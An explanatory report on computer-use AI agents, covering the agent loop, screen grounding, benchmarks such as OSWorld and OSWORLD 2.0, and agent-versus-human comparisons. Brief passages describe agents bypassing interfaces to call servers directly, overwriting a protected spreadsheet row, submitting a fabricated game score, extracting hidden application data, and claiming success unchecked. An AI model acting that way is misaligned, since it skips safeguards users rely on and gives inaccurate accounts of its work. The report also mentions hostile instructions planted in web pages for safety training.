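# What AI agents can do with a computer: operating software, adapting to local settings and carrying out long tasks

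## What a computer-use agent is and how it is tested

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software to reach a goal a person has set. The person types a request, such as filing an expense claim or tidying a spreadsheet, and the agent carries it out by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. In many cases it also runs commands and short programs. A chatbot, by contrast, gives advice and leaves the person to act on it. Since the agent uses the same screen and controls that people use, it can work with programs that have no interface for other software. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions design tools and old enterprise systems as examples.

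Models vary a good deal in how much of their work they do through the screen. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 long computer tasks from the XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tracked how several agents divided their effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, file operations and direct connections between programs. Claude Opus 4.7 put roughly 37% each into code and files and into the visible interface.

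### The agent loop

An agent is built around an AI model, which takes in text and images and produces text. The model cannot click anything itself, so the software around it, called the harness, does this. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, which are the actions the model may ask for. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command and reporting the output. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message instead of a tool call. Each turn of the loop is a step, and the full record of an attempt is its trajectory.

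The tools for working on a screen are mostly mouse and keyboard actions. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, lists 17 tools, including screenshot, zoom, left_click, scroll, type and wait. The developer's application runs every call, usually on a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Claude can also request several actions in one turn. The harness runs them in order and skips the rest if one fails. Most harnesses also cap the number of turns, because an agent that gets stuck could otherwise keep running indefinitely, running up costs for its owner.

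A model's context window is the maximum amount of text and images it can use at once, measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Each new prompt contains the earlier ones, so the prompt grows with every call, and Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of calls for one request. When the window fills up, the harness has to shorten the record, commonly by replacing the older part with a summary (compaction).

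The harness can greatly affect an agent's score. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, with a harness that OpenAI had adapted, and 66% with the test's standard one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the adaptation as a change to two settings that does not target the test specifically. ARC-AGI-3 is not a test of office software, but scores on such tests also depend on both the model and the harness, so two scores for the same model may describe rather different agents.

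### One small task from start to finish

Suppose a person has a file of orders open in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, and asks an agent to rename the column "Qty" to "Quantity" and save the file. With the tools described in Anthropic's documentation, an attempt could go like this.

| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The written request | screenshot |
| 2 | An image of the desktop with the spreadsheet open; the headings are too small to read | zoom, on the strip of screen that holds the headings |
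| 3 | An enlarged image of that strip; the third heading, in cell C1, reads "Qty" | A batch: left_click on C1, type "Quantity", key "Return", key "ctrl+s", screenshot |
| 4 | Four short acknowledgements and a new image; C1 reads "Quantity", and a box asks whether to keep the Excel file format | A batch: left_click on the button that keeps the format, screenshot |
| 5 | An acknowledgement and an image; the box has gone and the heading is right | No tool call; a message to the user that the column has its new name and the file is saved |

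Even this task can go wrong in several places. At step 3 the model has to give the position of C1 in the pixels of the full screenshot, although it read the heading from an enlarged image with a different scale. If the click lands one cell to the left, the agent overwrites the wrong heading and saves the change, while the harness reports success for all four actions. The mistake is visible only in the screenshot at the end of the batch, so the model has to check that screenshot to notice it. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and judge the outcome. At step 4, an agent that treated "ctrl+s" as the end of the job would have left the file unsaved.

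An agent with access to a command line could skip most of this and change the heading with a few lines of code. This is quicker but has its own risks. In one purchase-order task in *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the computer is in some state *s<sub>t</sub>*, which covers everything in its memory and on its disk. The agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, such as a screenshot, and chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. The computer then moves to a new state, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *T*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*), where *T* stands for whatever the software does in response. A reward function scores the attempt between 0 and 1. The process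 is "partially observable" because the agent sees only *o*, which may not show everything in *s*. For example, a screenshot may not show whether the new version of a spreadsheet is on the disk, so the agent has to infer it.

### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. OSWorld, a typical example built by Xie and colleagues, has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop.

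Each task begins with a starting state. Before each attempt, the software restores a simulated computer from a stored copy, downloads the files the task needs and opens the right programs, often with someone's work already in progress. The agent then receives an instruction in everyday language. A step limit ends attempts that make no progress. The limit was 15 steps in the original experiments, while *OSWORLD 2.0* allows up to 500. The newer benchmark also changes the computer's state during some tasks, with emails and chat messages that arrive partway through. Some tasks include a simulated user, a second AI model that answers questions from a limited set of facts.

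The grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. In OSWorld, it is a script that inspects the computer afterwards. For the spreadsheet task, such a script would open the saved file and check that C1 contains "Quantity" and that the rest of the sheet has not changed. It would ignore the agent's closing message, which may be wrong. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation is in the airline's database. Thirty of the OSWorld tasks are impossible because they ask for a feature that does not exist or no longer works, and the agent earns credit for these only by saying that they cannot be done. Some results are hard to check with a script, such as whether an edited image looks as the user asked. For these, *OSWORLD 2.0* uses an AI model as judge, with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and such judgments make up 11.53% of the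 total score.

Finally, an agent's score can be compared with a human baseline. In Xie and colleagues' study, people completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. They were computer science students with basic software skills who had not used these programs or seen these tasks before. An agent that scores higher than this has therefore outperformed capable newcomers, but a practised user of the same programs would probably do better than the students did.

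Strict completion, also called binary completion, is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement. Partial score is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent met. An agent that meets four-fifths of the checkpoints in every task gets a partial score of 80% and a strict completion score of zero.

An agent can look much better under partial scoring than under strict completion. In June 2026 the best agent on *OSWORLD 2.0*, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a strict completion rate of 20.6%. That September, OpenAI announced a result of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This was a partial score on the subset of tasks that run without internet access, so it cannot be compared with the 20.6% and can be compared only loosely with the 54.8%.

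### Reinforcement learning and the origins of computer use

A grader can also be used to train a model through reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, the grader scores the outcome of each attempt, and the training procedure makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to mark individual clicks as right or wrong, but the model gets little feedback. In experiments on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) gave the agent a positive reward only when it had completed the whole task. An agent that starts out clicking at random may never fill in a form correctly, and then it has nothing to learn from. Researchers have therefore often added human demonstrations for the model to imitate.

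The first research environments of this kind were web pages. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions and show how to answer them on real websites, and stored the web traffic so that agents could practise on unchanging copies. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) introduced MiniWoB++, a set of tasks that each fit in a window of 160 by 210 pixels. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a single agent that reached the average human score across the 104 MiniWoB++ tasks. They collected 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people, about 6,300 hours of work, and combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Agents trained with either method alone did much worse. The pages were still much simpler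 than real websites, and in the main experiments the agent could pick the text it had to enter from a list.

Companies began releasing computer-use products once general-purpose models could read a screen. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public test of the ability for developers that October and warned that the model still had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced the agent inside Operator, a product released that January to carry out errands on the web. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the developers' codename for the computer-use part of a later product, ChatGPT agent, was "World of Bits 2", a direct link to the early research. By 2026 the typical product was a general work agent, such as Anthropic's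 Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex or the open-source OpenClaw, which browses, manages files, writes and runs code, and operates desktop programs as needed. But Forlini noted in September 2026 that computer use was not yet a mainstream part of most people's working lives.

### Three separate abilities

One task in *OSWORLD 2.0*, filing a claim for travel expenses, requires three distinct abilities. The agent has to operate software, in this case an old-fashioned claims website with forms and upload buttons. It has to adapt to local context, meaning the facts particular to this employee and this employer. The account codes are in a policy document, some personal details appear only in an earlier claim, and the agent should ask the user when the evidence conflicts. It also has to sustain a long task, keeping amounts and attachments correct across several programs while a new email changes the plan.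 Claude Opus 4.7 carried much of the evidence through to the end, but the daily allowances and attachments were no longer exactly right when it submitted the claim.

An agent can be good at the first of these and poor at the second because they draw on different information. Menus and buttons are much the same for everyone who uses a program, so a model can learn them in training, but training doesn't cover a particular employee's staff number or a rule that a manager announced this morning. Such information is hidden state, which the agent has to find, infer or ask for. Small trials that OpenAI published in 2025 give a sense of how much missing information matters. OpenAI's agent succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts to find a concert hall in London on a booking website. The same agent succeeded in 8 of 10 when the request included exact hours and a hint to look in the filters section.

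Longer tasks are also harder because the agent has more chances to make mistakes and more to remember, and under strict completion a single error or forgotten detail can fail the whole task. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified, an updated version of OSWorld, but only 20.6% of those in *OSWORLD 2.0*, where the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The gap does not measure the effect of length alone, because the newer tasks also hide more information and involve more programs. The benchmark's developers therefore read through trajectories from three other agents and labelled whether each had reached a given difficulty and whether it had failed because of it. The agents did worst at recovering unstated facts, tracking many items, reconciling conflicting sources and keeping up with changes. They seldom failed because of basic clicking or coding.

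Conversely, of the tasks that people can finish in under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard. In one of these tasks, an advertisement drifts across the window of a travel-booking page. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent has to work from a screenshot, and although it locates the close button correctly, the button has moved by the time it clicks.

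## Reading the screen and choosing the next action

To click a button, an agent has to turn a description such as "the Save button" into a position on the screen. Researchers call this grounding. General-purpose models gained this ability only recently. In October 2024 the software developer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not give coordinates on a screenshot, but the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet could.

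### From screenshot to click

A step begins when the harness takes a screenshot, which is often too big for the model. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the limits for its Claude 4.6 models as 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. A 4K display measures 3840 by 2160 pixels, or 8.3 million, so the harness has to shrink the screenshot. Anthropic suggests 1280 by 720 as a safe starting size.

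The model then converts the image into tokens. Roughly speaking, it divides the image into small patches, represents each as a list of numbers and processes these together with the text of the request. A screenshot uses about 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. If a 1280 by 720 image uses 1,200 tokens, each token covers the equivalent of a square about 28 pixels wide, which is larger than many icons. Anthropic also advises developers to put the instruction before the image, because the model clicks more accurately when it can process the image in light of the instruction.

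Next the model picks a target and writes out its coordinates. Suppose the target is a checkbox and the model outputs (412, 233). The harness had shrunk the screenshot to a third of the screen's width and height, so it multiplies both numbers by three, clicks at (1236, 699) on the screen and takes a new screenshot. If the developer forgot the multiplication, the click would land about 950 pixels from the checkbox, and every other click would be misplaced too.

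Small targets leave little room for error. In Anthropic's example, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display is only about 5 pixels wide after the image is shrunk to 1280 by 720. A model aiming for the centre can be off by at most 2.7 pixels in any direction, about 0.2% of the image's width, and still hit the checkbox. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts larger images, up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side. At that size the checkbox is nearly 11 pixels wide and the margin doubles to just over 5 pixels.

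Zooming helps the model read a label or tell two icons apart, but it helps less with clicking accurately, because Anthropic's tool still takes coordinates from the full, shrunken screenshot. For very small controls, Anthropic suggests using keyboard shortcuts or the Tab key. On a Mac, Claude Code shrinks a 3456 by 2234 display to about 1372 by 887 pixels and has no setting to change this, so Anthropic tells users to enlarge the text and controls in the program itself.

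### ScreenSpot-Pro

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test of grounding on crowded professional screens. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB across three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience of a program recorded the examples, where possible during their ordinary work. They pressed a shortcut key to capture the screen, drew a box around the element they were about to use and wrote an instruction for it. At least two annotators then reviewed each example. A model passes an example if the point it gives falls inside the box.

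The average target takes up 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in the older ScreenSpot test, which used cropped images. On a 4K display, 0.07% is the area of a square about 76 pixels wide. That's much bigger than the 16-pixel checkbox, so a good average score on this test doesn't guarantee accuracy on the smallest controls.

When the benchmark was released, the specialist model OS-Atlas-7B scored 18.9%, the highest of any model that answered directly. GPT-4o, then a leading general model, scored 0.8%. Icons without text were far harder to locate than labelled elements. OS-Atlas-7B correctly located 4.0% of the icons and 28.1% of the elements with text. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the icons' specialised meanings, which rarely appear in the web pages that most models learn from.

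Much of the difficulty lay in searching a large image. When Li and colleagues cropped the image to the area around OS-Atlas-7B's first guess and ran the model again, its score rose to 40.2%. A more elaborate method, ScreenSeekeR, used GPT-4o to predict where the target was likely to be, for example near a related button, and OS-Atlas-7B to choose the final point. This reached 48.1% with no further training. GPT-4o could hardly locate anything by itself, but it could direct the search based on how programs usually arrange their controls.

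Newer models hardly need such help. On the same test without tools, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score amounts to about 115 misses in 1,581 attempts. In under two years, finding a described element on a still, high-resolution screen has gone from a major obstacle to an occasional source of error. However, in ScreenSpot-Pro the model is given a description of the right target, so the test does not measure how well an agent decides which control to use, as it must in a real task.

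### How models learn to use a computer

Developers first teach grounding with screenshots labeled with descriptions of elements and their positions. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reports that one earlier model, UGround-V1-7B, was trained on about 10 million such examples. The paper's own model learned through reinforcement learning to narrow its focus over several rounds before answering. It scored 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro after training on only 18,500 examples.

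The small number is a little misleading, because that model started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which had already been trained to operate interfaces. When the researchers started from a general image-and-text model, the same method raised its score by 11.9 points, from 26.8% to about 39%. The method helped in both cases, but the earlier training seems to have added about 14 points.

If training rewards a model only for hitting the target, a near miss scores the same as a click on the wrong side of the screen, so the model gets no signal that it was getting closer. Some newer methods give partial credit that decreases with distance from the target's centre, and they adjust the rate of decrease to the size of the element.

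A model needs further training to carry out whole tasks, usually in two stages. In the first, it learns from recordings of people doing tasks. Each recording is a series of screenshots with the action the person took at each one, and the model learns to predict that action from the request and what has happened so far. But skilled people make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one.

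Reinforcement learning in virtual machines can fill this gap. These are simulated computers that the training system can copy and reset. The system might start 16 copies from the same state and have the model attempt the task in each. If a checking script finds the correct file in three of them, training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in those three attempts. This is slower and more expensive on full desktops than on the small web pages used in early research, because every action has to wait for real software to respond.

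The model learns whatever the script rewards, so a careless check can teach the wrong thing. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives an example from its own quality control, in which a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a script that checks only the points along the way would also accept a driving route. Scripts that inspect only the final file reward any way of producing it, which may be one reason recent models so often write code instead of clicking. Developers can also use this kind of training for safety. For example, Anthropic places hostile instructions in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for refusing to follow them.

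### Other ways to read and act

Agents can also operate a computer by means other than screenshots and clicks. The main alternatives differ in how much of the computer they can reach and how much they depend on grounding.

| Input or output | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Works with any program a person can see | Small targets are hard to hit; every image takes up context |
| Accessibility tree: the list of controls that software provides for screen readers | Exact names, types and positions | Labels may be missing or wrong; drawings and charts may not appear |
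| Page source | Exact text, including parts off the screen | Web pages only; often very long; may contain hidden hostile text |
| Mouse and keyboard actions | Same reach as a person | Depend on grounding; many small moves |
| Generated code | Loops, conditions and many operations in one step | Can skip the program's own checks or damage a file |
| Native tools: functions that a developer writes for one program | Quick and easy to restrict | Someone has to build each one |
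| Batched actions | Fewer steps | Later actions rely on an old screenshot |

An example in OpenAI's developer guide shows how reading a page can remove the need for grounding. The agent's task is to make a visitor badge. It receives the page's text with a list of two controls, a text box with the reference "name" and a button with the reference "save". It types into "name" and clicks "save" without having to give a position in pixels. However, the agent can't use a control this way if it's missing from the list. Screenshots can also leave out controls. Anthropic warns that the operating system draws some dropdown menus outside the area that a browser screenshot captures, so the model may appear to fail at using a menu it cannot see.

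OpenAI recommends generated code for GPT-6 Astra and keeps its tool for structured mouse and keyboard actions as an alternative. A script can operate the interface by moving the mouse and pressing keys, with several actions combined in one step. This is useful for repetitive work, such as ticking forty boxes in a list with a short loop. A script can also change a file or contact a website's server directly, without using the interface.

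*OSWORLD 2.0* measured the effect of batching by running two Claude models with and without it.

| Model and setting | Steps per task | Tool calls per task | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 103 | 482 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 191 | 191 | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 161 | 597 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 318 | 318 | 13.9% | 49.1% |

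Batching roughly halved the number of steps, even though the agents took many more actions overall. It is less clear whether batching made them more successful. On 108 tasks, strict completion differed by about two tasks for Opus 4.8 and five for Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.7's partial score barely changed. The cost per task fell by only about 5% and 6% for the two models.

One early miss can spoil the rest of a batch, so Anthropic recommends batching actions that do not depend on one another's visible results, such as filling in several fields of a form. It advises against batching when the agent is exploring an unfamiliar program or recovering from an error.

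### Moving interfaces and delay

An agent bases each click on an image of the screen captured earlier. The delay rarely matters on an ordinary form, but it matters a great deal when the target moves, like the drifting advertisement on the travel-booking page. Suppose such an advertisement moves at 50 pixels a second and its close button is 20 pixels wide. A click aimed at the centre of the button will miss if it comes more than a fifth of a second after the image was captured. An agent that takes four seconds to respond will be 200 pixels out, however accurate its grounding was.

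To aim ahead of the pop-up, the agent would have to work out the pop-up's speed from at least two screenshots and predict its own delay to within a fifth of a second, even though that delay varies with how long the model reasons and how busy the servers are.

Current agents usually take minutes to complete a browser task. In June 2026 Stagehand, a toolkit for automating browsers, published results in which Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate model at 90.6% but took 530 seconds per task. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.3% in 185 seconds, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.8% in 113 seconds. These results suggest that choosing the most accurate model can mean a long wait, though the times are for whole tasks and don't show the delay before each click.

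An agent that is much too slow to click a moving button can still save a lot of time on a whole job by reading quickly and writing code. In simulations on *OSWORLD 2.0*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, whereas a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours. These times are not directly comparable, because the agents worked on a subset of the tasks and often did not finish them correctly.

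Steelman Labs, which is developing its own computer-use models, regards slow reactions as a basic flaw of the screenshot loop. The company's *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require an ordinary user's reaction time and motor control. People succeed at more than 95% of them, and the company wrote in July 2026 that models lagged far behind. It proposes that a large model do the planning and a separate, faster one control the mouse. The proposal is sensible, but the company offers a video demonstration and no scores, so it's hard to judge how well it works.

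A simpler measure can reduce wrong clicks, though it doesn't make a moving button easier to hit. Sample code from OpenAI checks immediately before clicking that the intended control is still under the pointer, and reports an error if it has moved. The agent can then look at the screen again instead of clicking on something else. Moving targets are also uncommon in *OSWORLD 2.0*, where only 6 of the 108 tasks involve a continuously changing display.

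### Code or mouse

An agent can also bypass a troublesome interface. One of those six tasks is to book a hotel suite on the travel page with the drifting pop-up. According to Steelman Labs, GPT-5.5 read the site's code, found the address where the page sends reservations and sent one there directly.

GPT-5.5 strongly prefers code, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 uses code and the visible interface about equally. The behaviour analysis for *OSWORLD 2.0* found that the two styles fail differently. GPT-5.5 did well when a task could be done through a structured route behind the screen but was weaker when an important rule appeared only in the visible workflow. In one presentation task, the user asked for the program's built-in Morph transition, and neither agent created it. GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered frames, while Opus 4.7 worked through the interface and produced pictures that roughly resembled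 the transition.

Switching back and forth may be worse than sticking to either style. MiniMax M3, which switched most often, scored zero on 45% of tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5. But the analysis covers only one run per model, and MiniMax M3 is a weaker model in general, so it may switch styles because it is already failing.

Steelman Labs argues that working around the interface mostly doesn't count as computer use, and that agents do it because they are bad at clicking. It adds that some work can only be done through the screen, that software may behave unexpectedly when an agent bypasses the interface, and that reverse-engineering a website takes far more computation than pressing a button.

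The evidence for this last point is weak. GPT-5.5, the heaviest user of code, produced about 37,000 tokens of output per task, a quarter of what Opus 4.7 produced, and their partial scores were nearly the same. Opus 4.7 finished more tasks (18.2% against 13.0%), and the two models differ in many other ways, but these figures are not evidence that relying on code uses more tokens. The company also overstated how often agents bypassed the interface when it said they did so in most tasks. Across 216 attempts by these two models, *OSWORLD 2.0* found them bypassing the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracting hidden application data in about 14%.

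The concern about side effects is more convincing. A web form may show a warning, ask for confirmation or enforce a rule that the server does not check, and an agent that contacts the server directly will miss all of these. Using the interface is also the purpose of some tasks. In one, Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game but instead tried to send the site a score of 150.

If a user wants a train ticket, buying the right one through a direct request seems perfectly good, provided that the user would have allowed it and that it skips no safeguard. But this success is much weaker evidence that the agent could use a program without such a route, for example one it can reach only through a remote desktop. A score on *OSWORLD 2.0* is therefore better evidence that an agent can get work done on a computer than that it can operate any interface a person can.

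## Short desktop and web tasks, compared with people

Claims that agents have reached "human level" at operating a computer often compare their scores on OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, with the 72.36% scored by a group of students. Several agents now score well above that. How much this means depends on what the tasks involve and what the students' score measured.

### What the tasks ask for

Most OSWorld tasks are small parts of a larger job. One reads, "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please," and starts with the presentation already open. In another, the agent must fill the background layer of an image with green and leave the other layer alone. This second task takes six actions, the median length according to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark in 2025. Only about 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions. In one of the longest, which takes 104, the agent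 must mark a set of multiple-choice exams for a teacher and enter the detailed scores in a spreadsheet.

Xie and colleagues drew many of the tasks from forums, tutorials and how-to sites, and 268 of the 369 involve a single program. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours writing and checking them. The tasks needed 134 different grading functions, because a script that checks whether the browser still has Amazon's cookies can't be used to check a table.

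Some errors got through anyway, and XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a repaired version that July. According to Epoch AI, the repair changed most of the instructions and grading functions, and the lab later altered about another 10% of the instructions. Most testers also leave out eight tasks that need a Google Drive account, leaving 361. Some of the rise in scores since 2024 may therefore come from the repairs.

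### From 12% to 90%

In the original experiments, the best agent used GPT-4 with a text list of the controls on the screen and completed 12.24% of the tasks. With only screenshots, no model completed more than 5.8%. The later results below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the scores that the benchmark's developers have verified.

| Date | System | Score | How it worked |
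|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | GTA1 with OpenAI's o3 | 53.1% | Screen and code |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Screen |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | Screen and code, ten attempts per task |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | Screen and code |
| April 2026 | Holo3, a model specialised in computer use | 80.4% | Screen |
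| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Screen and code |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Screen |

When agents overtook the students depends on whether an agent may make several attempts at a task or use a separate channel for running code. Agent S3 was first, in December 2025, but it made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. A version that made one attempt averaged 66.0%. HIPPO Agent beat the students' score with a single attempt in February 2026, and Holo3 did so without a separate channel for running code in April. Most of these scores come from one run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

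GPT-6 Astra came out after the latest of these results. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested it and many other models on 50 OSWorld tasks, chosen to keep scores and rankings close to those on the larger set. With partial credit, Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all scored 91.6%.

When models from three companies get the same score, they are probably losing points on the same few tasks. In five runs at a lower reasoning setting, Astra never fully completed six of the 50 tasks. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of OSWorld tasks had serious errors, so some of the missing points may be impossible for any agent to earn. If so, a score of around 90% is close to the highest possible, and OSWorld can no longer be used to distinguish between the best models.

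### What "human-level" means here

The students were new to LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the other programs, so someone who uses them every day would probably do better. Any time limit seems to have been generous, since a significant number of tasks took the students 15 minutes or more.

It's less clear why the students failed more than a quarter of the tasks, because Xie and colleagues did not analyse their errors. Epoch AI assumes the causes were ambiguous instructions, low motivation and broken tasks, and its examples make this plausible. In one task, the first textbox on each of three slides must be aligned right, centre or left, but it is unclear whether to move the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was usable. Another task is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the grader requires a time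 of noon on both days, which is not in the instruction.

The students did about equally well in every type of program, from 70.5% for browsing, email and media to 75.0% for operating-system tasks. If unfamiliar software had been the main obstacle, we might expect their scores to vary more. Unclear instructions and carelessness would affect every category, so they seem more likely causes of the failures, but this is weak evidence because the categories are broad.

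Another problem with the comparison is that the students attempted the original tasks, while the agents in the table attempted the repaired ones. If the repairs removed impossible or misleading tasks, people would probably score higher on the newer version too. Claude Fable 5's lead of almost 14 points may therefore be overstated, though only a new human study could show by how much.

"Human-level" on OSWorld means that an agent completes more short tasks than bright newcomers did on an earlier version of the test. That is an achievement, given that the best agent in 2024 completed one task in eight.

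### How much of OSWorld needs the screen

Epoch AI also examined how much an agent could do without clicking. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where a user types commands. In one of these, the user wants to force a frozen LibreOffice Writer to close from the command line. In another 30%, an agent could replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts, for example to fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with the values above them. These figures are careful estimates, based on one reviewer sorting every task and a second checking a random sample.

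Graders that check only the final state accept work done by clicking or by running code. When Epoch AI wrote its review, systems with a tool for running code scored considerably higher than screen-only agents. Agents labelled "screen" in the table above can also run code, because they can use the mouse and keyboard to open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI found models without a code tool doing this, and shows Claude Sonnet 4 installing two Python packages to build a table of contact details. A higher OSWorld score may therefore come from better clicking, better scripting or better guesses about what an unclear instruction means.

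### OSWorld-Pro

A grader that looks only at the result also can't show where a failed attempt went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was designed to show this. It divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, and an agent has to finish the earlier subgoals before it can attempt the later ones. The tasks involve an average of 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and 79 of them test whether agents can handle other versions of Linux and other desktop layouts.

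The researchers, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, had 25 annotators and reviewers label recorded attempts step by step, which took 5 to 20 hours per task. An AI judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol scored the models, and the researchers used the human labels to check it. In 94.1% of cases, the judge agreed with the human labels on whether a subgoal was complete, compared with 95.6% for a second person. An agent passes a task only if it completes every subgoal that the annotators considered possible.

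Claude Opus 5 passed 75.7% of the tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 77.7%, but that is a lead of only about six tasks. MiniMax M3, which anyone can download and run, fell much further, from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9%. It passed 10.1% of the tasks with unfamiliar Linux systems and layouts. Wang and colleagues suspect that such systems are rare in training data. On OSWorld, MiniMax M3 had scored higher than the students and only eight points below Opus 5, so a score above the human baseline evidently doesn't guarantee a similar result on similar tasks on a slightly different computer.

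The step-by-step labels also show what kinds of mistakes the agents made. Basic clicking is mostly a problem for weaker models. Among clicks aimed at a feasible subgoal, 85% to 93% made progress for the Claude and GPT-5.6 models, compared with 39% for MiniMax M3. In one case, MiniMax M3 missed the button to close a window. Dragging and moving the pointer were harder, and made progress 41% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 74% for Opus 4.8.

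Strong models also wasted steps. In one task, Opus 5 was stuck for 59 steps, taking actions unrelated to the goal, but eventually completed every subgoal. OSWorld would have recorded this as an ordinary success. Agents differed in how long they pursued impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8 and MiniMax M3 spent 80.7.

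Two agents with similar scores can also fail in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 74.8% of the tasks, about the same as Opus 5, but it completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals, compared with 85.6% for Opus 5. Sol apparently got closer to finishing the tasks it failed. For a user willing to complete the last part by hand, that could matter more than the difference in pass rates.

### Websites and phones

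Live websites are awkward to use in a benchmark because they change. About 10% of OSWorld tasks depend on live web data, according to Epoch AI. In one task, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and the grader checks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site could make the task impossible to pass.

WebArena, an older web benchmark, avoids this by running its own imitations of real sites. Xie and colleagues gave people 100 of its tasks under the same conditions as their own tasks, and the people completed 88%, with a median time of 35 seconds. Other tests, such as Online-Mind2Web, send agents to the real internet. Scores from such tests call for some caution because flawed evaluation has inflated the reported success of web agents, according to research cited by Aggarwal and colleagues.

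On phones, the usual test is AndroidWorld, which runs its tasks on an emulated Android device. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as having reached a "saturation point" for specialised agents on simpler single-app tasks, meaning that these agents do so well that the test hardly distinguishes between them. This is good evidence that they can change a setting or add a contact, but much weaker evidence that they can complete an errand involving several apps.

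### Time, actions and cost

In 2025 agents were far slower than people on desktop tasks. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds. Calls to large models accounted for most of the delay. Each prompt included the history of the attempt, so later steps could take three times as long as the first ones. GTA1, one of the two agents the paper studied closely, cost an average of $2.43 per task.

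Abhyankar and colleagues worked out a minimal sequence of human actions for every OSWorld task. The average length of these sequences ranged from 2.8 actions in GIMP to 13.2 in the spreadsheet program. They concluded that even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary.

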